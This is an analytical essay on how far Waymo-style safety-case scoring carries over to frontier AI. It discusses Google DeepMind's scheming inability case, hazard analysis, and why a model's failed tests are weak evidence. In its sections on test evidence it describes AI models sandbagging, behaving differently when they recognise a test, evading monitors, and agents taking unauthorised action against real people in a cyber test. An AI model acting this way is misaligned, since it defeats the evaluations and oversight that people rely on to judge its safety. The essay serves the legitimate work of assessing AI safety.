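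The other rows are less helpful. The claim that the model does worse than people on the stealth tests gets two good scores, even though the model did about as well as people on two of the five tests. The implementation support score depends on whether the company ran the tests, and the evidence status score depends on whether it ran them competently. Neither score depends on the results. That is fine for a claim that a team tests every release, because a failed test supports that claim as well as a passed one, but the results matter most for a claim about what the model can do.

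The claim that scheming requires basic situational awareness gets a good score for evidence that doesn't establish it. An assessor who reported only the three scores could miss both problems. Using Waymo's wider Case Credibility Assessment as well would probably expose them, because it also checks coverage and the argument as a whole.

### Claims about a process and claims about a model

"The team reviews its test scenarios every quarter" is a claim about what people do, so it is true, or very nearly so, if the procedure requires quarterly reviews and the records show that they happened. "Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks basic situational awareness" describes a property of the model. No procedure or record can make that claim true, and it could be true even if nobody had ever tested the model.

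The obvious way to adapt Waymo's method is to treat testing as the process. Procedural support would depend on whether the developer had specified a test method with pass thresholds, and implementation support on whether it had run those tests on the model in question. Google DeepMind does fairly well by this standard. It described the tests, set a pass threshold, ran the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used them again for Gemini 3 Pro.

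But a developer could score equally well with eleven arithmetic puzzles if it specified them carefully, chose a pass mark and kept perfect records of the model's failures, and it would learn nothing about situational awareness. The adapted scores do not cover whether failing the test means lacking the ability, whether the model tried, or whether the system that employees use has abilities that the tested one did not.

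Car tests also differ from real driving, but a collision test measures something very close to the outcome that matters, and engineers can compare a simulator with real braking distances. Google DeepMind has to argue that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, and then that a model without that ability won't cause harm. A single success shows that a model can do something, but repeated failures might only show that nobody has found the right way to prompt it.

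A developer could avoid the difficulty by rewording the claim as "We test every new model for situational awareness before release", but the claim would no longer be about safety. Waymo's scores would suit the reworded claim well, and the Gemini 3 Pro report would count as implementation evidence. A claim that a model is unable to do something needs to be assessed by someone who understands the tests and the model, in a way that is closer to ISO 26262's assessment of the product than to its audit of processes.

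Process scores still have a place in such a case. In one of their counter-cases, the reviewers object that Google DeepMind relies only on tests of the product and offers no assurance that it controls changes between model versions, that someone independent has checked the test software, or that safety staff can overrule commercial pressure. If Google DeepMind added claims about these processes, an assessor could score them much as at Waymo. For example, a claim that no person or AI agent had altered the test software would need a written access policy and an access log.

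Good process scores would make the test results more trustworthy, but the tests would still measure the same things. An assessor should therefore score each claim about testing separately from the inability claim it supports, and explain in words how far the results justify inferring inability.

### Should developers write safety cases at all?

All of this assumes that a developer should try to argue that its model is safe. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thinks this is the wrong exercise for informing the public. Greenblatt writes that asking researchers to argue for safety would have "bad epistemic effects", because they would look for reasons to believe the model is safe. The problem would be worse at a company that intended to go ahead anyway and wanted the document to make it look good.

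Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports that collect the most important evidence for and against danger. A report would cover incidents, interviews with employees, how well the company kept its commitments, and risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. The company would not need to judge the level of risk. Independent experts would review the report and anything the company had removed from the public version. Anthropic's risk reports, with METR's reviews of them, resemble this proposal.

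Greenblatt also thinks it is not enough to check whether companies comply with their safety policies, because those policies are "extremely weak and vague". Waymo's implementation score has the same limitation, but that is not a reason to drop it, since Greenblatt's own risk report would also cover whether the company had kept its commitments.

The main argument against Greenblatt is about the burden of proof. Evidence about AI risk is sparse, and companies can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them. If a company must make a case for safety and fails, outsiders can say that it should stop. If it only has to report the evidence it has, and it has little, readers may wrongly conclude that there is little danger. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects that they would write bad safety cases and that the criticism "your safety case was poor"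 would not persuade anyone to act. Under the proposed compromise, a developer might still write a safety case, which would appear in the risk report along with criticism of it.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, reply that Greenblatt is criticising a poor version of the safety case. Engineers call a document that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues cite the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan when discussing this danger. In their view, a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout a system's life, starting before it is built. Much of the work on frontier AI instead starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong.

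They compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers consider an engine safe because of the decisions they made to reduce its risks, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the argument. For a frontier model, the equivalent would include evidence about the choice of training data, the training methods, and whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Google DeepMind's scheming case contains almost none of this, so the criticism applies to it.

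Their reply explains how a good safety case would avoid Greenblatt's problem, but not why a company under commercial pressure would write one. The scheming case gives some support to both sides. Phuong and colleagues themselves raised half of the doubts on the reviewers' list, which counts against the idea that writing a safety case keeps people from seeing risk. But they also kept their conclusion without resolving those doubts, as Greenblatt would have predicted.

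Writing a safety case can change what researchers work on. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a member of a team with more than two years' experience of the subject recalls preparing detailed cases for hypothetical future models. When the team had to write about models in use, it had to establish what security measures and what evidence from inside the models it actually had. The speaker says this changed the team's focus "quite dramatically", and found the change useful. This is one insider's account of the benefit to the team, and it doesn't show whether the finished document would mislead readers. The four person-months of outside review suggest that finding out takes far more work than most readers can do.

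## Can a safety case be scored if its hazards cannot all be listed?

Waymo's assessors score claims and evidence, so a hazard that no claim mentions gets no score. A safety case can therefore score highly throughout and still omit the main danger. Google DeepMind's scheming case had such a gap. Its top-level claim also covered disasters that a misaligned model causes openly, but its argument did not address them.

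Leaving out a hazard can even improve the score. In an earlier example, a claim about collisions had twelve sub-claims. Eleven scored 3, and the one about severe crashes scored 0. The table shows what happens if the developer deletes that sub-claim.

| Method | Severe crashes score 0 | No sub-claim about severe crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| Minimum | 0 | 3 |
| Average weighted by severity | 1.57 | 3.00 |
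| Profile with no total | Eleven 3s and a 0 | Eleven 3s |

The vehicle is just as dangerous as before. Taking the minimum score stops strong sub-claims from hiding a weak one, but it does not account for a missing one. An honest team that never thought of severe crashes would write the same eleven sub-claims.

In 2023, Favarò and colleagues named "a sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards" among the assumptions behind Waymo's acceptance criteria. They also noted that engineers can trace the path from cause to harm only for hazards they know about.

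### Unknown hazards on the road

An operational design domain (ODD) rules out many hazards, so nobody has to list them. If a company keeps its vehicles off freeways, its safety case needs no claim about merging into fast traffic. The limit is reliable because the company decides where its vehicles drive.

Surprises remain within any ODD, and ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, includes a procedure for them. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they cause hazardous behaviour, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains. They then try to make the set of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes how developers test the known hazardous scenarios, explore for unknown ones, then evaluate the remaining risk. If the risk is too high at any step, they modify the system. After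 release they keep looking for problems, and according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), they also check whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

Nobody can write a test for a scenario they haven't thought of, so known and unknown scenarios need different evidence. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistics-based testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low. Suppose a fleet drives three million miles that are representative of its operational design domain (ODD) without any hazardous event that its engineers had not foreseen. The engineers can then be 95% confident that such events happen less than about once per million miles, even though they can't name any of them.

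The number of unknown scenarios is a poor guide to their risk, because a developer that has found 990 out of 1,000 hazardous scenarios may still have missed the worst one.

### Waymo's discovery rate

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a new release is ready. They cover:

- system safety, cybersecurity, and verification and validation
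- collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, and improper stops or strandings
- compliance with road rules, and behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users
- high-severity risks, the worst plausible effects of software bugs, risk management, and safety in the field.

Each criterion heads a branch of Waymo's safety case. The ninth, on high-severity risks, deals most directly with unlisted hazards. Waymo checks how well it has covered the foreseeable scenarios with a high potential for injury and predicts how its automated driving system (ADS) would perform in them. It also judges how well it is reducing the number of such scenarios it doesn't know about, for example by tracking how often it discovers a new one.

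A standard estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, shows why a falling discovery rate is good news:

P(the next event is of a new type) ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of dangerous events observed so far, and n₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 400 events and 20 types have occurred only once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 5%. With 800 events and four such types, the chance is about 0.5%. Waymo's criteria don't specify this formula, but any inference from a discovery rate uses the same logic.

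The estimate depends on the next event arising in the same conditions as the earlier ones. If the company expands from a sunny city to a snowy one, it can infer little from its earlier record about how many new types of event to expect. Conditions can also change without any decision by the company. A low discovery rate in the autumn of 2025 would have been little help to Waymo in anticipating the San Francisco power cut that December.

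The rate can also fall because the company is looking less hard or because its staff are sorting unfamiliar events into familiar categories. An assessor therefore needs to know how much searching the company did and how it decides that a scenario is new.

Waymo takes some account of changing conditions by using data from earlier configurations only while they remain "behaviorally relevant and in scope". Managers can also approve a release with restrictions, such as excluding denser fog from the ODD, capping the fleet's mileage, allowing less driving in some cities, or introducing the release in stages. These restrictions limit the harm from unlisted hazards as well as listed ones. However, Favarò and colleagues publish no targets, and the judgement about unknown scenarios is qualitative, so an outsider can't tell what discovery rate would delay a release. They do report that a single event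 has blocked an entire deployment.

### Why general-purpose models are harder

A frontier model usually has nothing like an ODD. Buhl and colleagues note that developers typically release these systems to many people and leave their uses open. A developer therefore can't list everything users will ask a model to do, in the way a driving company can name the cities where its vehicles operate.

New tools and users also arrive after release. A company might use a model to draft letters one month and give it access to its servers the next. This creates routes to harm that testing the model alone could not examine. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) therefore focus on the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. They explain that established risk assessment works in fields such as nuclear power because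 engineers can specify and bound the ways a system might fail, but they can't do this for frontier AI.

Adversaries make the discovery rate much less useful. People who want to misuse a model look for its weaknesses and can share what they find, whereas ordinary road users don't look for weaknesses in a car. Testers who keep using the same methods may find fewer new problems each month until an attacker tries something different. The estimate above then fails, because the attacker deliberately chooses an event the developer hasn't prepared for. Driverless cars have attackers too, which is why Waymo has a cybersecurity criterion, but anyone with access to a public model can try to misuse it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list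 misuse scenarios.

Capabilities also change between versions, and developers discover many of them only after training. Lee and colleagues add that a company building on another developer's model may not control when that model changes, so it can't assume it is still using the version it assessed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the assessor's task to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

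Some hazards missing from a list are easier to find than others. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish risks that nobody is aware of or understands from risks that experts understand in principle but existing tests miss. A more careful search can find the missed risks. For the unforeseen ones, they recommend repeated assessment and a generous safety margin.

### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, think work on frontier safety cases starts too late. Clymer and colleagues, for example, wrote their framework for decisions about a particular "deployment window". By then, the developer has chosen the training data and the model's design, either of which may create a hazard. Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

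Their alternative, published in March 2026, starts with hazards. Engineers identify the events that could cause harm and remove the source where possible, or else make the harm less likely or less severe. They record each hazard and the action taken in a hazard log, and a named person decides whether to accept the risk that remains. In Britain, that person must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the effort and expense of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

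The top-level claim in the worked case is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument covers two hazardous events. One involves capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. For each event, the argument describes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence from published research.

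In a short example of reducing the weapons risk, the hazard comes from information in the training data, which is too large for the developer to clean completely. Training the model on people's ratings of its answers makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't eliminate them, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The person responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including the possibility that training on people's ratings has made the model more inclined to flatter its users.

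That side effect is a good reason to start with hazards. A new problem caused by a safety measure fits in a hazard log, but it has no obvious place in a case that only reports tests for dangerous capabilities.

The worked case doesn't solve the problem of unlisted hazards. Feakins and colleagues call its two events "two of many" and acknowledge that it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify. Even if both events had perfect support, the top-level claim would still depend on all the others. That is acceptable in an illustration, but an assessor of a developer's real safety case should reject the same inference from two events to "no catastrophic impact".

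The choice of severity threshold can also keep hazards off the list. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who should decide. A developer that considers only catastrophes may never record the smaller failures that could lead to one.

### Searching systematically

Developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasts, but Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found no description of a systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius proposes Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which carmakers may already know. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper that applies STPA to an autonomous vehicle, notes that an annex to ISO 21448 illustrates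 the method.

Analysts using STPA first list the losses they want to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, they ask whether it could be unsafe if someone:

- fails to take it
- takes it when it is harmful
- takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order
- continues it for too long or stops too soon.

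Finally, they look for reasons this might happen. For example, a safety team may have the power to shut down an AI agent but delay because managers want to finish an urgent project. A search for broken parts would miss this hazard because every component works as designed.

Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent used inside a company, and found technical, human and organisational causes of harm that the sketch had not made explicit. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius did not compare STPA with another systematic method. The result therefore shows that STPA can find missing hazards, but not that it finds more than the alternatives. STPA may not take much work. In a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least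 four major incidents.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic frontier developer that uses a coding agent internally. They reconstructed the company from public documents. They identified six types of loss, eight hazards, and four ways in which safeguards could weaken through ordinary use. They also found about 50 points on which the published frameworks were incomplete or inconsistent.

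Two of the results show problems that tests of a model would miss. The public documents name someone who can temporarily expand a model's deployment before a full audit, but nobody who can reduce it. When a company switches to a new model, the company's monitoring may still suit the old one, so the safeguards can suddenly weaken even though nobody has changed them.

Carlucci and colleagues caution that a developer may have assigned a responsibility internally without publishing it, and that other analysts would plausibly identify different hazards. They did not estimate how likely the hazards were, because the necessary operational data are not public. One of the three methods assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't cover a model that is trying to evade its monitors. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the same family of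 methods to classify causes of loss of control, with an intelligence agency's chat-monitoring agents as its example.

Wisakanto and colleagues do attempt estimates. Their assessors work through a taxonomy of a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it can access and act on, and the areas of society it could affect. They trace paths from these features to possible harms, and from harms back to the features that would enable them. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because they have little history from which to calculate exact probabilities.

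The taxonomy should help assessors notice combinations they would have missed in a workshop, although if a category is missing, they could overlook everything that belongs in it. The estimates are more doubtful. Carlucci and colleagues point out that catastrophic loss of control has no past cases, and that there is no accepted way to divide the path to it into steps that assessors can quantify. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what that is.

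### One missing capability, many hazards

A developer doesn't always need a complete list. An inability claim can exclude many hazards at once, including ones that nobody has thought of:

1. Every route to a given harm requires a certain capability.
2. The system lacks that capability, even with all the tools and help available to it.
3. Therefore no route to that harm is open.

For example, if a delivery robot's motor can't take it above walking pace, its engineers don't have to list every software fault, broken sensor or hacker that might otherwise make it drive into a pedestrian at high speed on a level pavement. None of these could make the motor go faster. The engineers still have to consider other harms, such as the robot blocking a fire engine.

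This breadth is an advantage, and one reason developers have relied on such claims. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes inability arguments as the main way developers argued that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds a practical reason, that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk.

The argument works when the need for the capability follows from the nature of the harm. A model that cannot write a working program cannot write malicious software by itself, whatever a user asks. If the developer has only looked at ten routes to a harm and found that each needs the capability, an eleventh route might not need it. The CrowdStrike outage showed how someone could cause enormous damage without the stealth that Google DeepMind treats as necessary in its argument.

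A broad description of the harm also makes the first premise harder to defend. For example, a model that can't program might still contribute to a cyberattack by writing an email that tricks an employee.

The second premise can fail when something else supplies the missing capability. When Barrett and colleagues reused Google DeepMind's argument for their imaginary robotics company, they noted that tools, memory and accumulated context might give a system stealth that the tested model lacked. They left this doubt open and rated it high. They also noted that an AI might use strategies unlike any human's, so a comparison with human ability could understate the risk, but they found no alternative threshold. A separate difficulty is whether a failed test shows that the model lacks a capability.

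Barrett and colleagues thought many of their doubts "would be fatal for an inability argument alone", and saw a strong case for removing the inability argument and relying on safeguards. But many safeguards work only against routes that someone has anticipated. For example, a filter for known attacks may miss a new one. The exceptions are restrictions that close many routes at once, such as giving an agent no network connection. These work much like a missing capability, and an auditor can check a network connection more easily than the limits of what a model can do.

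Inability claims will also become unavailable as models improve. GPT-6 Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability, so OpenAI could not credibly claim that it is too weak to enable serious cyberattacks.

### How assessors could account for missing hazards

One fix is to add a separate claim that the developer carried out a specified hazard search before each release. Waymo's scores would suit this claim well, because an assessor could check the written method, the dated records of the analysis and the hazard log.

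These scores would show that people searched as planned, but not how much they missed. Two teams working separately could provide a rough estimate. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. Biologists use the same kind of information to estimate the size of animal populations:

Estimated total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the teams found 46 different hazards, which suggests that about four are missing. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams share a blind spot, or the worst hazards are the hardest to imagine, the true number is higher. The estimate is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If the two lists have little in common, the search is clearly far from complete.

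Developers can also limit their claims to named deployments. A claim might cover one version of a model, used by a company's own engineers, with specified tools, memory and permissions. This is the nearest equivalent to an ODD, and it makes the hazard search and the inability argument more manageable. But Wisakanto and colleagues warn that writers may exclude risks by choosing a conveniently narrow setting. The limit should count only if the developer can enforce it. For example, a company can block an internal agent's access to the internet, but it can't make a public chatbot safe by prohibiting misuse.

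Expiry conditions would deal with some changes after an assessment. Google DeepMind expected its scheming conclusion to hold for about four months, but a model or its tools can change much sooner. It would be better for a claim to lapse when a specified event occurs, such as a new model version, a new tool, longer memory, a wider group of users or an unfamiliar type of incident. Discovering a new way to bring out a model's abilities should also count, because it can make the model more dangerous in practice without changing the model itself. A company that uses someone else's model would need the supplier to tell it about updates. Mylius notes that a safety case built from STPA makes it easier to find the claims that a change affects, so the developer need not start again each time.

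A recorded search for defeaters, the specific reasons to doubt a case, can expose gaps in the list. In their 2025 checklist for cyber inability arguments, Barrett and colleagues suggest including at least one threat absent from the literature. They also suggest checking that separate safety cases don't rely on incompatible assumptions. A developer could satisfy the first suggestion with a token entry, so the record should show who searched, how long they spent and why they dismissed any doubts. Carlucci and colleagues set a good example by reporting two possible failure patterns they had considered and dropped. One was unrealistic given the safeguards they assumed, and the other amounted to ordinary software quality management.

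The results of this work should affect the score for the whole case. The developer could add a claim that its sub-claims cover the important hazards in the named deployment, and the assessor could cap the top-level claim's score at the score of this coverage claim. Deleting the sub-claim about severe crashes would then lower the overall score, if the assessor noticed. For a widely available general-purpose model, the coverage claim would probably score badly even after a thorough search. The developer should then claim only that it has controlled the hazards on its list, and explain why it thinks the unlisted ones are an acceptable risk.

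## Can tests of a frontier model provide sound evidence?

A self-driving car company can gather much of its safety evidence on the road. It has crash records from millions of miles, simulators it can check against those records, and statistics on how often human drivers crash. A frontier developer has to rely mainly on tests of its model, and a model can fail a test for reasons other than a lack of ability.

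### What road miles can show

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a certain kind of event, such as a death. If these events happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

r ≈ 3 / n

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles do no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million miles with one. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

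Waymo reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Being just short of the 275-million-mile target doesn't show that Waymo has almost proved its vehicles cause fewer deaths, because the target applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. The miles also cover many software releases, and the national death rate includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison.

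Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide better statistics.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |

The first row implies that Waymo had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Luck could account for part of the difference, but if Waymo's true average over that distance were 8 or more, the chance of 3 or fewer crashes would be less than 5%. For deaths alone, the national rate predicts only about 3 over the same distance, so even zero deaths would be barely distinguishable from chance.

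The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates, weighted toward the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most. People don't report every crash to the police. Waymo corrects for this in its figure for all injuries but not in its figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those two probably make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the vehicles travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

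A company also needs evidence about a release before that release carries passengers. Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo predicts a release's collision rate by combining observed collisions and near misses with simulations of how they could have turned out. Engineers can later compare the prediction with what happens on the road, so they have a good chance of finding out if a simulator makes a release look safer than it is.

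Simulation can also make rare events easier to study. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose a test that outsiders could run without knowing how a vehicle's software works. Serious events are so rare that collecting enough of them would take billions of ordinary miles. The simulator therefore makes dangerous situations more common and gives each resulting crash less weight, a technique called importance sampling:

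Estimated crash rate = (1 / N) × Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of simulated trips, and cᵢ is 1 if trip i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The situation in trip i, xᵢ, has probability p in real traffic and q in the simulator. If the simulator makes a sudden lane change by another car 1,000 times as common as it is on the road, a crash in that situation counts as one thousandth of a crash. The method gives the right answer only if p is accurate, but engineers can estimate p from recordings of real traffic. Nobody has a comparable record of everything that users and attackers will ask a new AI model to do.

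### How do driving companies know when to stop testing?

Even with road data, companies have no agreed rule for when they have tested enough. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. The practitioners described a mixture of requirements, coverage measures, mileage targets and engineering judgement. Some checked whether a vehicle kept behaving as expected over more miles. Two relied partly on experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough, and two said that time and resources affected how much they tested. One arranged evidence in Goal Structuring Notation but still found it hard to decide what counts as "safe enough".

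The practitioners also said that a simulator good enough to test how a vehicle plans its route may be unsuitable for testing its cameras, because lighting and reflections are hard to reproduce. They added that a trained model can behave differently after engineers convert it to run on the vehicle's smaller computer. The companies had ways to reduce both problems and to find more scenarios, but no established method for deciding when their scenarios were comprehensive enough.

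The study had only nine participants, and the researchers recruited seven of them through existing contacts. They also relied on what participants said and did not inspect the companies' tests. Even so, a frontier developer should not expect a simple pass mark to settle its own safety case when companies with far better data still depend on judgement.

### Why a model's failure is weaker evidence

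An inability claim depends on a model's failures, which are harder to interpret than its successes.

Part of the difficulty is that developers test proxy tasks, not the harm itself. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks that tested particular cybersecurity skills. It finished a simulated 32-step attack in only 3 of 10 attempts, although it completed 22 steps on average. A reader who saw only the 73% could easily have overestimated the model's ability to carry out a whole attack. Failure on a proxy task can also lead readers to underestimate the risk, if a real attacker has an easier route than the one the testers chose.

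People may also misjudge which tasks are hard for a model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of two OpenAI models by Irregular, a security company. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 14% of Easy challenges, 15% of Medium ones and 17% of Hard ones. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the labels matched what was difficult for Sol. A safety case that argued "the model fails easy tasks, so it will fail harder ones" would need better support than the labels.

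A further problem is elicitation, or drawing out everything a model can do. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) warns that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk", because attackers use complete systems. If a developer had cited an early failure as evidence that a model lacked the ability, a better harness for the same model could have proved the developer wrong.

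A model might also recognise that it is being tested, or fail deliberately, and Google DeepMind's scheming safety case did not rule out either possibility. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a deeper gap between the tests, which record behaviour on specific tasks, and the safety claim, which is that the model lacks a capability.

A model that recognises a test of ability can distort the result only if it also has some tendency to do badly. Recognition alone may distort a test of good behaviour, because a model can behave well while it believes someone is watching. This was METR's concern about Anthropic's alignment tests.

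In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had found much higher emissions by measuring the cars on the road. Engineers wrote that software to cheat, but a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. There may also be no safe equivalent of a road test for a model's most dangerous abilities.

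Finally, developers can't observe repeated catastrophes. By the same 3/n rule, showing that a risk is below Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million per year would take about 30 million years without a catastrophe. Running more copies wouldn't shorten the wait if the limit applies to all of them together. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same for the whole period, which isn't true of a product that changes every few months.

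Driving companies can partly get round this problem by studying minor crashes, and AI developers also have incidents to study. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AI agents took sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. Such an incident shows that the behaviour is possible, but nobody knows how many incidents of this kind to expect for each catastrophe. Traffic researchers can estimate that ratio for crashes because they have enough of them at each level of severity.

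### What is one failed test worth?

A likelihood ratio shows how much these doubts matter. It is the probability of a result if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and the model fails a test for it. An incapable model would fail with probability 0.95, because it might occasionally pass by luck. A capable model would fail with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is:

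0.95 / 0.05 = 19

An assessor who began with even odds would now have odds of 19 to 1 that the model is incapable, or 95% confidence.

Now suppose there is a 40% chance that a capable model underperforms, and that a model that does so always fails. The other 60% of the time, it fails with probability 0.05 as before. The probability that a capable model fails becomes:

0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.43

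Although the test and its result haven't changed, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.43, or about 2.2, and the assessor's confidence is only about 69%.

| Chance that a capable model underperforms | Probability that a capable model fails | Likelihood ratio | Confidence from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 19 | 95% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 9.7 | 91% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 6.6 | 87% |
| 20% | 0.24 | 4.0 | 80% |
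| 40% | 0.43 | 2.2 | 69% |

Even a 5% chance of underperformance therefore roughly halves the strength of the evidence. Poor elicitation has the same effect, so the calculation doesn't depend on the model having hidden aims. If there is a 40% chance that the testers' harness is too weak to bring out the ability, the confidence is again 69%.

Running more tests helps little. An assessor who treats three failed tests as independent would calculate a likelihood ratio of 2.2 × 2.2 × 2.2, or about 11, which would give nearly 92% confidence. But a model that underperforms on one test may well underperform on all of them. If it does, a capable model fails all three with a probability of just over 0.40, and an incapable model with a probability of 0.95³, or about 0.86. The ratio is then only about 2.1. Three failures are slightly weaker evidence than one because even an incapable model had three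 chances to pass by luck.

The same caution applies to Google DeepMind's sixteen tests. More varied tests can reduce the chance that one badly designed task caused the failure, but they don't make a cause that affects all of them any less likely.

The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's case made this comparison in words rather than numbers, partly because the items of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". The 40% above is no better founded than the figures the reviewers declined to give. A developer can still use the calculation to see which assumption matters most, which here is the chance that a capable model would fail.

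### How quickly does the evidence expire?

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the company's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Before releasing its successor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that preliminary results were too strong to rule out a Critical rating. By September, it had rated Astra Critical.

The AI Security Institute has since tested both models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Zero Energy has stronger security than the network in the institute's April test and no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The institute also tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

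| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 completed | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. This implies a success rate of at least 78% under the test conditions, with 95% confidence. No human helped the models. The article also reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra.

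How far the results apply outside the test depends on its conditions. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what someone using the public version could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network. A real company might notice an intruder and respond. Thesis9 also reports that a setup error gave the model a head start, but if Sol had it too, the error doesn't explain why the newer models did so much better.

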